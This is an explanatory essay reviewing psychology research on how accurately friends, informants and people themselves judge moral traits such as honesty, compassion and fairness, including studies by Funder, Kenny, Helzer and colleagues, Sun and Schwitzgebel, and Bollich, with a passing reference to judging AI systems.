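# How accurately people judge moral character from everyday interaction, and what this means for judging AI systems

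## What does it mean to judge someone's character accurately?

Person perception is the branch of psychology that studies how people form impressions of one another. Much of the research concerns personality traits, the fairly lasting patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that distinguish people, and some of it concerns moral traits such as honesty and kindness. People act on their impressions of these traits when they choose a friend, hire an employee or lend money, and they now form similar impressions of the AI systems they talk to. Funder recounts in *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter of his personality textbook, that psychologists studied the accuracy of such impressions fairly actively from the 1930s to about 1955, then mostly left the subject alone until the mid-1980s. They stopped because checking a judgment requires someone who knows the right answer, and it was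 not clear who that could be.

Moral character consists of a person's lasting tendencies to think, feel and act in morally good or bad ways. *Moral Character* (2025), a handbook chapter on the research, describes these tendencies as fairly consistent across situations and over time, a claim psychologists have long disputed. Defining character this way makes judgments of it hard to check. One kind act does not establish a tendency. Character also includes thoughts and feelings, so a man who hands in a lost wallet only because a camera is pointing at him has not shown that he is honest.

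People can't see traits directly, so they infer them from behavior. In an example from Kenny (2020), *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, Jack sees Jill punch Mike and infers that she is aggressive. Jack is the judge and Jill is the target. If two judges disagreed about Jill's height, a tape measure would settle the dispute, but no instrument measures her goodness. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, call such an instrument a "moralometer".

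To get past the old doubt, Funder treats a judgment of personality like a psychological test and asks whether it agrees with other evidence. He uses the duck test, by which something that looks, walks, swims and quacks like a duck is very probably a duck, but could still be a clever machine. If a judge thinks a student is conscientious, the student's parents and friends agree, and the student then turns up on time for three semesters, the judgment is probably right, though never certain.

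### Three stand-ins for the truth

Researchers check a judgment against a measure called the criterion. According to Kenny's *Interpersonal Perception* (2022), this is typically the target's own ratings, the ratings of informants who know the target well, or the target's observed behaviour.

People have a great advantage in judging their own character because they were there for everything they did and know what they were thinking at the time. But they also have the most to lose from an unflattering answer. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a 2014 study by Sedikides and colleagues in which prisoners rated themselves as more moral, kind, honest, trustworthy and dependable than the average member of the community. The one exception was law-abidingness. If everyone inflated their ratings by the same amount, the ranking of people would stay the same. But better people may also judge themselves more harshly,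 which can reverse the ranking.

Informants (friends, relatives, colleagues) have less pride at stake than the targets they rate, and a researcher can average several informants' ratings. But targets tend to nominate informants who already think well of them. Self-ratings and informants' ratings also carry different information. In *What is the moral person like?*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson studied two samples totalling 458 people and separated moral impressions into three parts: what targets and informants both see, what only the target sees, and what only others see.

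Observed behaviour seems to avoid both kinds of partiality, but researchers can watch only a few acts, which may represent a person badly. They can easily record whether someone misreports a coin flip to win money in a laboratory, but the result may reveal little about how that person treats a spouse. Cheating on the spouse would reveal more, but people take care to hide it. Even when researchers can observe an act, its meaning may be unclear. They often treat keeping a bonus payment, when one could donate it, as a sign of selfishness. But Carlson and Crockett, cited by Sun and Schwitzgebel, found that 47% of online workers gave financial need as their main motive for keeping the money.

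The psychologist Arie Kruglanski observed that the measure of truth in these studies is itself somebody's perception of a person, so all "accuracy" is a form of agreement. This objection is strong against self-ratings and informants' ratings, but weaker against behaviour that a researcher can count. Kenny (2021) describes a study in which he and Maurice Levesque had women rate one another before they had interacted, then filmed them in conversation. The women whom others had rated as more talkative did talk more, and counting minutes of talk requires no opinion about anyone's personality. Honesty is harder to measure this way because dishonest people try to hide their dishonesty.

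Consensus, the agreement among different judges about the same person, is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, appears to have thought highly of his fellow Nazis' moral character. If a researcher had asked Eichmann and his colleagues to rate their own and each other's character, the ratings might have agreed closely even though all of them would have been wrong.

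People can also innocently make the same mistake about themselves that others make about them. Kenny imagines someone who falsely believes he is athletic and therefore wears athletic clothes. Strangers see the clothes and conclude that he is athletic. Their ratings match his own, so they would count as accurate in a study that uses self-ratings as its criterion. This match between self-ratings and others' ratings, called self-other agreement, is the most common measure of accuracy because it is the easiest to collect.

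### From correlations to right and wrong judgments

Researchers usually report accuracy as a correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures go together. At 0 there is no linear relation between them, and at 1 each predicts the other perfectly. The values in between mean little to most readers, so Funder translates one of them into a table. He imagines a study of 200 people, half of whom rate themselves high on some trait and half low. Strangers also rate half of them high and half low. If the correlation between the two sets of ratings is .30, the people fall out like this:

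| | Strangers rate the target high | Strangers rate the target low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target's self-rating is high** | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| **Target's self-rating is low** | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With a correlation of .30, the strangers judge 65 of every 100 people correctly, compared with 50 if they guessed at random. The 65 comes from adding half the correlation, .15, to .50. By the same rule, a correlation of .14 means about 57 correct judgments in 100, and .36 means 68.

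Kenny estimates that a single judge's first impression of someone's personality has an accuracy of about .16, which he converts to 58 right in 100. For judges who know the person well, his estimate is .32, or 66 in 100, so even they are wrong about one time in three. Both estimates draw on personality and behaviour in general, not moral traits specifically.

The conversion is rough and slightly overstates accuracy, because it treats people as either high or low. If ratings follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the middle, a correlation of .30 puts closer to 60 people in 100 on the matching side. "Right" means only "in line with the criterion", so if the criterion is a prisoner's flattering self-description, a judge who agrees with it counts as right. A correlation also doesn't show inflation that all informants share, since r would stay the same if every informant added a point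 to every rating.

Correlations also make it possible to compare consensus with accuracy. Melinda Blackman and Funder showed judges videotapes of people in conversation. Some judges saw five minutes and others up to thirty, and each then described the personality of one person on the tapes. Consensus among the judges hardly changed, at .24 after five minutes and .26 after thirty. Accuracy, measured against that person's self-description, rose from .21 to .27. Funder attributes this pattern to stereotypes. Judges who have seen very little of a person rely on shared assumptions about people with that look or manner, so they agree even where they are largely wrong. With more footage, they drop some of those assumptions and become somewhat more accurate, while agreeing about as much as before. The gain in accuracy was statistically reliable but modest, at about three more correct judgments in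 every hundred by the conversion above.

### Four steps from trait to judgment

In his Realistic Accuracy Model, published in 1995, Funder explains how a person can judge a trait correctly in terms of four steps. The target must do something relevant to the trait, the behaviour must be available to the judge, and the judge must detect it and then use it correctly. Funder's example is courage. A man runs into a burning building and saves the family inside (relevance). A passer-by is on the street at the time (availability), notices what he is doing (detection) and concludes that he is brave (use).

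Honesty leaves more room for error. Suppose Nadia wants to know whether Tom, who works beside her in a shop, is honest about money. If the shop takes only cards, Tom has no chance to steal from the till and a thief in his place would behave the same way, so even years of blameless work give Nadia little relevant evidence. If the shop takes cash and Tom pockets a customer's change on Nadia's day off, the act is relevant but not available to her. If he does it while she is serving a queue two metres away, it is available but she fails to detect it. If she sees him pocket the money but assumes he is keeping it safe for the customer, because he has always been so pleasant, she has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

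A failure at any step is enough to spoil the judgment. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 40% of the time. Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that some moral traits are easier to observe than others. People find it hard to hide a lack of compassion, but to catch a lie, a judge has to know both the truth and that the target is misrepresenting it.

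In this model, clear thinking does not guarantee good judgment. Efforts to improve accuracy have traditionally trained judges to reason better, which helps only at the last step. Funder gives the example of a boss who loses his temper when he hears bad news. His employees learn to hide their mistakes, so he ends up with a poor idea of how they perform, however carefully he weighs what he sees.

### What the target, the judge and the pair contribute

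When one person calls another honest, the rating reflects more than the second person's honesty. In the late 1970s, David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed a method for separating such ratings into their components, which they named the Social Relations Model (Kenny, 2021).

*Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) gives the example of a team of four people, A, B, C and D, in which A trusts B a great deal. This might be because everyone in the team trusts everyone else, because A is a trusting person, because the others all trust B too, or because of something particular between A and B. A researcher can't tell which from one rating, so they have every member rate every other member, a round-robin design, and compare the averages.

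Say the team rates trustworthiness from 1 to 10 and the average of all the ratings is 6. A gives teammates an average of 7, one point above the team, and that point belongs to A as a judge. B receives an average of 8, so two points belong to B as a target. On this basis A should give B a 9. In fact A gives B a 10, and the last point belongs to the pair:

rating (10) = team average (6) + judge (1) + target (2) + pair (1)

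With a single round of ratings, the last term also contains random error, since A might have ticked a different box on another day. Researchers separate out this error by repeating the measurement or asking several questions about the same trait.

We can measure the size of each part by how much it varies across many people. If everyone gives some targets high honesty ratings and others low ones, the target's part is large, meaning that consensus is high. Kenny reports that among strangers who rate each other's personality traits, the target's part accounts for 20% of the variation and the judge's for 33%. Among people who have known each other for a long time, the target's part accounts for 39% and the judge's for 22%. The pair's part accounts for about 40%, often more than either individual's.

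The particular pairing of judge and target can account for much of the variation in ratings, even for moral qualities that one would expect everyone to recognise. Kenny (2021) describes a study in which he and Benjamin Meagher asked active church members how far each fellow member was a "spiritual model", a person they would want to emulate. The target accounted for 27% of the variation and the pair for 60%. Members who found another member exceptionally inspiring usually inspired that person in return.

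A friend's opinion of someone's honesty thus depends on the friend's general view of people, the history of their friendship, and what the person is like. Averaging the opinions of many judges tends to cancel out the first two and leave the third. It doesn't remove errors that all the judges share, as the stereotypes in Blackman and Funder's experiment and the case of Eichmann's colleagues both illustrate. The influence of a particular friendship isn't always an error, either. A person may be more honest with one friend than with anyone else, and that friend's high rating then correctly describes how the person behaves with that friend.

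### Why no instrument measures goodness as a whole

Sun and Schwitzgebel consider the most ambitious version of the problem, which is whether anyone could measure how morally good a person is overall, compared with other people. They think this is unlikely. Such a measure would work only if there were facts about overall goodness. It would also have to include the right characteristics, weight them properly, and mean the same thing regardless of who used it and whom they rated.

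In the simplest design, people rate how moral someone is from 0 to 100 and decide for themselves what "moral" means. Sun and Schwitzgebel test this design on two imaginary targets. Abigail is more compassionate and fair than Chien-Ho, but less pure and less respectful of authority. One judge, Ishtpreet, cares only about compassion and fairness and rates Abigail higher. The other, Barny, counts all four virtues equally and rates Chien-Ho higher. Neither judge has missed anything about the targets, and they differ only at the last step of Funder's model. If the four virtues do matter equally, Barny is right, but Sun and Schwitzgebel assume this only for the sake of the example and call it disputable.

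People largely agree on which traits are relevant to morality. When students at two American universities rated the moral relevance of a list of traits, the two groups' ratings correlated at .98. But this agreement doesn't settle how much weight each trait should get. There may be no common scale for deciding whether someone stingy but fair is a better person than someone generous who plays favourites.

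Researchers could fix the weights themselves and judge every target by the same standard. But they would have to defend that standard, and a defensible standard can differ greatly from what people ordinarily mean by a good person. A strict utilitarian measure, which counts only the total welfare someone produces, would rank a devoted parent who never gives to charity below a man who is nasty to everyone around him but saves two lives a year with his donations. Besides these conceptual problems, self-ratings, informant reports and observed behaviour all have weaknesses as measures. Sun and Schwitzgebel expect any practical measure to have a small to medium correlation with actual goodness at best.

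Sun and Schwitzgebel argue that a scientific label would make people surer of a moral verdict than they should be. They are answering the objection that people already judge one another's morals all the time, and badly, so even a mediocre instrument might be an improvement. If every employer used the same instrument, the same people would also lose out everywhere, whereas today someone misjudged by one employer can hope for better from the next.

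Schwitzgebel and Sun take a moderate position. Schwitzgebel began the paper as a series of pessimistic reflections, then invited Sun into a partly adversarial collaboration, and she remains considerably more optimistic than he is about measuring broad moral traits. Both think people can make rough moral comparisons even where precise ones are impossible. For example, Stalin was clearly a worse man than Martin Luther King, whatever Stalin's virtues and King's vices. They also doubt that people's impressions of their associates' morality are completely uncorrelated with the truth. They recommend that researchers study narrower targets, such as honesty or particular acts of compassion. Serious difficulties remain with these, but judges have less room to disagree about what they are judging.

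## How far do friends, family and colleagues agree about a person's character?

Friends, relatives and colleagues often see a person in everyday life, so researchers ask them about the person's character and check whether their answers agree with one another and with the person's own.

This agreement also bears on an older doubt about whether people have a stable moral character at all. In a 1928 study, Hartshorne and May tested children's honesty in several settings and found that cheating on a test only modestly predicted cheating at a game. The philosopher John Doris later drew on results like this to argue that, put crudely, "people typically lack character". A woman's mother, flatmate and boss see her in different situations, so if Doris is right, their opinions of her should be largely unrelated. If their opinions match, she probably behaves somewhat similarly at home and at work.

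### Six traits, 173 targets and 493 informants

For *Agreement on the perception of moral character* (2014), Helzer, Furr and colleagues recruited undergraduates and residents of Winston-Salem, North Carolina, as targets, the people whose moral character would be rated. Each target named up to eight or nine relatives, friends or coworkers, and the researchers wrote to these informants for ratings. Of the 263 targets, 173 had enough usable ratings to stay in the analysis, and most of those 173 were rated by only a few informants.

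Targets rated themselves, and informants rated the targets, on 41 statements, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The statements covered fairness ("Treats everyone in a similar way"), honesty ("Tells the truth"), compassion, temperance ("Rarely overindulges"), concern with doing the right thing, and general morality ("Is a moral person"). Helzer and colleagues also combined all six into one score for global moral character. The table gives the correlations between a target's self-rating and one informant's rating, and between two informants' ratings of the same target.

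| | Target and informant | Two informants |
|---|---|---|
| **Global moral character** | .36 | .24 |
| Temperance | .42 | .35 |
| Fairness | .30 | .20 |
| Moral concern | .28 | .21 |
| General morality | .26 | .15 |
| Honesty | .20 | .09 |
| Compassion | .15 | .22 |

An informant and the target would agree about global character 68 times in 100 by Funder's conversion, and two informants would agree about honesty only about 55 times. The targets' answers were unusually inconsistent across the honesty questions, which may have lowered their agreement with informants. But this can't explain why informants disagreed with each other, since the informants' answers were reasonably consistent.

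These correlations are lower than those for ordinary personality traits. Much personality research uses the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, a study of 921 people, self-ratings and ratings by people who knew them correlated at between .63 and .72 for four of the five traits and at .42 for openness.

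Helzer and colleagues also asked whether judges agree about a person's pattern of strengths and weaknesses, such as being very compassionate, fairly honest and poor at resisting temptation. Across fairness, honesty, compassion and temperance, the patterns that targets and informants described correlated at .73 on average. Most of that agreement arises because nearly everyone is rated high on compassion and lower on temperance, so descriptions of two different people would also match quite well. After the researchers subtracted the average person's pattern, the correlation fell to .32, and the corresponding correlation between informants was .30. Informants therefore knew something about how a particular person differed from most people.

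### Hidden traits and flattering ones

Five graduate students rated each of the 41 statements on how desirable the quality was and on how much they would judge it from behaviour rather than from thoughts and intentions. Targets and informants agreed less about the more desirable qualities (a correlation of -.37 across the statements) and more about the more observable ones (.29). Agreement between informants followed a similar pattern.

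People find it harder to agree about moral traits because these depend heavily on motives, which are hard to observe. Two colleagues can watch someone stay late to help a coworker and reach opposite conclusions about whether he is compassionate. They would agree more easily about whether he is talkative, because that depends on how much he talks, whatever his reasons.

The desirability of a quality can lower agreement. Hardly anyone wants to call a friend immoral or admit to being immoral, and this reluctance adds error to the ratings and pushes them towards the top of the scale. Informants gave targets an average of 4.56 out of 5 for general morality, but 3.58 for temperance. When almost everyone scores 4 or 5, the ratings hardly distinguish one person from another. Helzer and colleagues couldn't tell how much observability and desirability each contributed, because the most observable qualities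 were also the least desirable.

Agreement among informants about global character was .36 for the community members but only .08 for the students, a figure the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The gap was wider for temperance, at .51 for community members and .04 for students. The consensus in the full sample therefore comes mostly from the 100 community members and their 283 informants. The students had about as many informants each, so a shortage of raters does not explain the difference.

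Helzer and colleagues suggest that the students' informants, many of them parents, blamed lapses on immaturity or peer pressure and still thought well of the students. These informants did use a narrower range of ratings, near the top of the scale. The informants also knew the students at different ages. A mother's rating covered eighteen years or more, and a college friend's perhaps one. If character settles with age, both could be right about the years they saw.

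### Could everyone agree and still be wrong?

Targets and informants might agree because they all rely on the same misleading cue, as in Kenny's example of the athletic clothes. They might all mistake cheerfulness for honesty, for instance. Helzer and colleagues reply that research has begun to show that people's moral cues are accurate, but the three studies they cite concern facial structure, which has little to do with how a friend of ten years forms an opinion. They also argue, more convincingly, that people rely on stereotypes less as they get to know someone, and that targets know themselves best. If stereotypes produced the agreement, informants should therefore agree with each other more than with the target, but they agreed with each other less. This makes stereotypes an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out other shared mistakes.

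Another worry is the halo effect, in which one good impression raises ratings of unrelated qualities. A well-liked person with high self-regard would then get high moral ratings from themselves and others, deserved or not. Helzer and colleagues asked informants how much they liked the target and enjoyed the target's company, then controlled statistically for their answers. Agreement between targets and informants stayed at .36, and agreement between informants rose slightly, to .28. But people mostly nominate informants who are fond of them, so liking probably varied too little for this test to reveal much. The results on patterns of strengths are better evidence against this explanation, because a halo that raises every rating equally leaves the pattern unchanged.

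Informants might also simply repeat what targets tell them about themselves. Helzer and colleagues argue that people would boast about their most desirable qualities, so agreement should be highest on those, but it was lowest. This argument is weak because those qualities were also the hardest to observe, and agreement falls when ratings bunch at the top of the scale, whether or not anyone boasts.

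By a rough calculation, if informants only repeated the target's self-rating, each with some random error, two informants should agree at about .36 × .36, or .13. They agreed at .24, which suggests that they had also noticed things for themselves. But the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from .13 to .36, so the sample is too small to settle the question.

### Friends who assume they are alike

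Helzer and colleagues did not test for assumed similarity, the tendency to rate others as being like oneself. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends, and both are honest about money. Ana has never seen Ben handle money, but she assumes he is like her and rates him as honest. Ben also rates himself as honest, so their ratings agree even though Ana has observed nothing relevant.

People are especially likely to project their own level of honesty onto others. *Seeing me seeing you* brought together nine studies of strangers and found that assumed similarity was strongest for the traits most closely linked to personal values. These included Honesty-Humility, the trait in the six-factor HEXACO personality model that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. According to PsyPost's *Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share*, long-married spouses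 strongly resembled each other on only two of the six traits, Honesty-Humility and openness. The spouses generally assumed much more similarity than there was.

*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2013) tested how much agreement remains after accounting for people's tendency to see their own character in others. The researchers surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well about Honesty-Humility and guilt proneness, the tendency to feel bad about one's own wrongdoing. Participants projected their own character onto their partners to a moderately high degree. But agreement between self-ratings and partners' ratings was still moderately high after the researchers statistically removed both the real and the assumed similarity within pairs. Low scores on both traits also went with more delinquency and misconduct at work, whether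 the ratings came from the participants themselves or from their partners.

*Self-Other Agreement For The Ratings Of Hexaco Traits*, a study of students and their friends, helps explain why projection inflates agreement so little. The students' and friends' self-ratings of Honesty-Humility correlated at only .14, so the pairs were not much alike on this trait. The students' self-ratings correlated at .31 with their ratings of their friends, the highest assumed similarity for any of the six traits. Projection produces agreement only where the judge assumes a likeness that exists, so here it would account for about .04 (.14 × .31) of the .48 correlation between the students' ratings of their friends and the friends' self-ratings. Projection could contribute more among spouses, who resemble each other more.

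Self-ratings and observers' ratings on the HEXACO model's traits also agree to a high degree, according to *Meta-Analytic Investigations of the HEXACO Personality Inventory(-Revised)* (Moshagen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 549 samples with 316,133 people. Honesty-Humility may still be harder to judge than the model's other traits. In the study of students and friends, agreement on it was .48, the lowest of the six, compared with .64 for extraversion.

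That .48 is well above the .20 that Helzer and colleagues found for honesty, but Honesty-Humility also covers greed and a sense of entitlement, and a friend can notice a taste for expensive watches more easily than an insincere compliment. Helzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people agreed much less about sincerity than about fairness, greed or modesty. The study of couples also found less agreement about sincerity, which PsyPost suggests may be hard to judge even after nearly thirty years of marriage.

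Other research on honesty in the narrow sense has found similarly low agreement. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, targets and informants rated the targets on a long list of character strengths. The typical correlation between their ratings was .37, and honesty had the lowest, at .17. Informants' ratings of a target's honesty correlated very slightly more strongly with the target's self-rated modesty, at .18.

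### How much of a moral impression is shared

Pringle and colleagues split moral impressions into three parts and measured the size of each: the view a person shares with others (moral character), the view only that person holds (moral identity), and the view only others hold (moral reputation). Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes the two samples in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*. The first was 266 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga, whose friends and relatives also rated them. The second was 192 people from McGill University and the wider community, who each brought someone who knew them well. In both samples, the researchers accounted for the tendencies to agree with statements regardless of their content and to describe people favourably.

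Among the students, the view shared by the person being judged and by others accounted for less than a fifth of the overall impression. The person's private view accounted for about a quarter, and the view held only by others accounted for much less. The results were similar in the second sample. In both samples, the habit of describing people favourably had a strong influence.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that liking made no difference, because the two studies removed different effects. Helzer and colleagues removed only an informant's liking for a particular target, whereas Pringle and colleagues removed a general tendency, in targets as well as informants, to give favourable answers. A person can have that tendency without being especially fond of anyone they rate.

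The shared part is small but seems to contain real information. People who scored high on it tended to be more conscientious, more respected and higher in Honesty-Humility, and to give more in a laboratory game, but they did not make better first impressions. People with a high moral identity, who thought better of themselves than others' ratings would suggest, endorsed moral principles more strongly. Perhaps people judge their own goodness partly by how much they care about morality, which others can't easily see.

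People may not realise how much others' views of their character differ from their own. In *Influence of peers' actual appraisals on moral self-representations of Chinese adolescents*, teenagers' moral self-ratings correlated at .73 with the ratings they thought their peers would give them, but at only .24 with the ratings their peers actually gave.

### When people rate morality in general

*Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (Sun and Goodwin, 2020) found even lower agreement about morality in general. The study included 800 targets and 958 informants who knew them well. Its main aim was to learn which traits people wanted to change, so it also collected ratings of the targets' current traits, including overall morality ("being a person of strong moral character" and "acting morally").

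Schwitzgebel (2019), in *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!*, drew attention to how poorly people's ratings of their own moral character matched informants' ratings of them. For general morality, the two correlated at .15 in one sample and .10 in the other, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlations for honesty, fairness and loyalty were little higher. Careless informants can't explain the poor match, because the same people's ratings mostly correlated at between .5 and .7 on non-moral traits, including vague ones such as aesthetic sensitivity.

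Schwitzgebel suspects that people often misjudge both their own morality and their friends'. People may excuse their own behaviour, or know of good reasons for it that others don't. Friends may be forgiving, or may never learn of the worst things a person has done. He also suggests that self-ratings of morality are almost unrelated to actual morality. The data can't establish this, because errors in either rating could produce a low correlation between them.

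The correlations of .15 and .10 are well below the .36 for global character, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. The .36 is based on 41 statements about six traits, and random errors largely cancel out over that many answers. Suppose a target's and a friend's opinions of the target truly correlate at .40. A study with measures as consistent as those of Helzer and colleagues would find a correlation of about .35. If half the variation in each measure were random error, the study would find only .20.

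With a broad question, each judge also has to decide what "moral" means, so a target and a friend, like Ishtpreet and Barny, may give different ratings without disagreeing about anything the target has done. This is less likely with a more specific item such as "Rarely overindulges".

The fairest comparison in the earlier study is therefore its general morality scale alone, on which targets and informants agreed at .26. That scale was internally consistent, so random error is not the main reason agreement was below .36. Schwitzgebel describes Sun and Goodwin's targets as psychology undergraduates, and the students in the earlier study agreed with their informants at only .23 even on global character. The remaining gap is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

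The two studies conflict over compassion. Targets and informants agreed least about compassion in Helzer and colleagues' study, at .15, but it was among the moral traits with higher agreement in Sun and Goodwin's two samples, where correlations for this group ranged from .2 to .5. It is therefore unclear whether friends judge compassion well. They judged honesty poorly in both studies.

### Who gets asked

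In most studies of this kind, the targets choose their own informants, much as job applicants choose their referees. In the first study of *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality* (Leising, Erbs and Fritz, 2010), which involved 403 people, informants who liked a target more gave a more flattering description. Their descriptions of different targets were also more alike. Friends' ratings therefore vary less from target to target, which lowers their correlations with other measures. This narrow range may explain some of the weak agreement about moral character, even if friends privately see larger differences than they report.

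In their second study, Leising and colleagues asked 90 people to name someone they did not like, then asked each of these targets to nominate informants of their own. The new informants liked the targets very much and described them very positively, so even someone with a poor reputation in one circle could find warm referees in another. The informants' descriptions also largely matched the average target's self-description, so they contained little about the particular person.

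Missing replies may also affect the results. Sun and Schwitzgebel suspect that informants with a low opinion of the target are less likely to take part. They may worry that the target will find out, even when promised confidentiality, or feel that it is mean to judge the morals of someone they know. These worries are weaker when informants are asked about a trait such as talkativeness.

Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, pooled 152 samples with 33,033 people and found that others generally rate a person no more harshly than the person rates themselves. Average self-ratings and informants' ratings on the Big Five differed by about 0.04 standard deviations. Only strangers were noticeably more critical than the people they rated.

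Informants have rated targets higher on moral traits than the targets rated themselves. In Helzer and colleagues' study, informants' average ratings were higher on every trait except compassion. In Sun and Goodwin's two samples, informants rated the targets' morality at 4.5 and 4.4 out of 5, while the targets rated themselves at about 4.0. This may reflect modesty in the targets, kindness in their friends, or both.

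Knowing someone well and liking them have different effects on a rating. Leising and colleagues found some evidence that informants who liked a target less were more accurate. Informants who felt they knew a target better were more willing to say negative things, but agreed no more closely with other raters. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite later work by Wessels and colleagues, in which informants who knew the target better were more accurate and less flattering, while those who liked the target more were less accurate and more flattering. On that evidence, the best informant knows the target well and doesn't particularly like them. Leising and colleagues recommend choosing informants without considering the target's preferences where possible, but people who know someone well usually like them too.

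## Do character ratings predict what people do?

An informant's rating is only an opinion, even when the informant knows the person well and has no wish to flatter them. To find out whether it is right, researchers have to compare it with what the person does. This is hard to do for kindness or honesty, because few people behave naturally when a psychologist is watching.

### Recording everyday kindness

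Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, avoided this problem by using the Electronically Activated Recorder, a pocket-sized device that switches on at intervals and records up to 50 seconds of sound at a time. They analysed recordings from 186 adults, including arthritis patients, women with breast cancer and their partners, and volunteers in a meditation trial. Everyone wore the device for one or two weekends, and it recorded about 4% to 9% of the time, depending on the group. The wearers knew that researchers would study their daily behaviour, but the researchers had not mentioned morality.

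Three assistants listened to every clip in which the wearer spoke and noted which of 14 behaviours they heard. Seven counted as good: showing affection, thanking, praising, sympathising, offering help, apologising and expressing hope. The other seven were sarcasm, bragging, condescension, complaining, criticising, blaming and pessimism. People differed a great deal. The average person criticised someone in 4.6% of their clips, but one woman did so in 22.2% of hers, and ten people never did. Some of the categories are debatable. For example, the researchers count "I doubt this medication will help" as pessimism, but a patient who says that may be right.

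A few days of recordings can fairly test a friend's opinion only if they show how the wearer usually behaves. In the meditation trial, 73 people wore the recorder on two weekends about ten weeks apart. The correlation between the two weekends was .58 for showing affection and for criticizing, but only .05 for thanking people. The average person thanked somebody in about four clips over both weekends, which is too few to show who is usually grateful.

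Other correlations look too high. Offers of help correlated at .83 across the two weekends, although the assistants agreed poorly about which clips contained one. The same assistants coded both weekends for any given person, so a group that tended to interpret speech as offers of help would have made that person look consistently helpful. The correlations for affection and criticism are more trustworthy because the assistants agreed well about those behaviors.

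For her doctoral dissertation, *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors* (2016), Bollich compared people's reports of moral behaviour with audio recordings of their daily lives. She asked 216 undergraduates how they behaved in everyday moral matters such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. Up to five peers of each student, 982 in all, answered confidentially about the same behaviours. The students then wore recorders over several days, and trained assistants coded the recordings. Students' and peers' reports agreed moderately with each other, but neither corresponded well with the recorded behaviour.

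Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, as with Kenny's man in athletic clothes. If Bollich had only checked whether the students' ratings of themselves agreed with their peers' ratings of them, she would have concluded that both groups were fairly accurate.

The students and peers reported on the same behaviours that the assistants coded, so the vagueness of moral words doesn't explain the poor match. Random variation from one weekend to the next explains some of it. No friend could predict behaviour as irregular as thanking was in the earlier study. But affection and criticism were steady enough in that study that friends should be able to predict them to some extent, unless students are much more changeable than older adults.

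Perhaps friends judge character by something other than how often a person says kind things. A student who says "thank you so much" to every cashier will score higher on recorded gratitude than one who seldom says it but never forgets a favour, and their friends may reasonably think the second student more grateful. Friends also see only how the student treats them, whereas the recorder picks up conversations with parents, flatmates and strangers. If this explanation is right, friends' opinions contain real information that a daily count of kind remarks doesn't capture.

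The recordings also leave out much of what people mean by character. They don't capture gestures, motives or copying on an exam, and heroism is too rare to turn up in a few days of clips. Sun and Schwitzgebel consider the method well suited to studying compassion, which people often express aloud, but poorly suited to studying dishonesty. Bollich's result is therefore strong evidence against people's reports of everyday warmth and courtesy, but it doesn't show whether friends can tell who would steal.

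### Where ratings do predict conduct

Researchers mostly study fairness and honesty using games played for real money. In the Dictator Game, one player receives a sum and decides how much of it, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. Thielmann, Zimmermann, Leising and Hilbig (2017), in *Seeing is Knowing*, tested how well self-ratings and informants' ratings predict prosocial and moral behaviour. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment*, by the philosopher Westra, reports that people whom informants rated high on Honesty-Humility tended to divide the money more fairly. The informants had formed their opinions in ordinary life, so they must have noticed something about these people that carried over to an unfamiliar task.

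Pringle and colleagues found a similar link in their second sample, using a laboratory public goods game. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the group. A selfish player can contribute nothing and still take an equal share of the pot.

Self-ratings also predict cheating. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2025) gave 1,916 people two tasks in which they could earn money by being dishonest, and compared the results with their answers to a wide range of personality questionnaires. Honesty-Humility was the strongest and most consistent predictor. Several measures of agreeableness, the Big Five trait closest to kindness, were also linked to honesty. But according to the University of Marburg's *New publication* (2024), a notice about the study, none of them improved the prediction once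 the researchers knew a person's Honesty-Humility, so people who are pleasant to deal with are not necessarily honest about money.

These links are real but mostly small. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled 770 studies of personality and behaviour in such games and found correlations from about -.18 to .26, depending on the trait. Even the highest correlation would, by Funder's conversion, place only about 63 people in 100 correctly in the more or less generous half.

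The participants in this research also had little to gain from describing themselves flatteringly. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a 2017 study by Anglim and colleagues, which compared people who filled in the HEXACO questionnaire for a job application with people who filled it in for research. The applicants rated themselves half a standard deviation higher on sincerity and 0.86 of a standard deviation higher on fairness. An employer who used the questionnaire to screen applicants would therefore be using it under much worse conditions than those in the cheating experiments.

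*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* found a link between low ratings and misconduct outside the laboratory. This link is harder to interpret than a laboratory result because researchers can seldom watch employees steal or lie, so they usually have to ask people about it. Someone candid enough to admit to being greedy may also be candid enough to admit to taking things from the office, which would strengthen the link between self-ratings and reported misconduct. But the link also held for other people's ratings of the participants, which is harder to explain by the participants' candour.

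The largest body of evidence on others' ratings concerns the Big Five, not moral traits. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which others had rated the personalities of 44,178 people. These ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than people's own ratings did. Adding them to self-ratings also improved the predictions, so friends and colleagues knew something useful that the people they rated either didn't know or didn't report.

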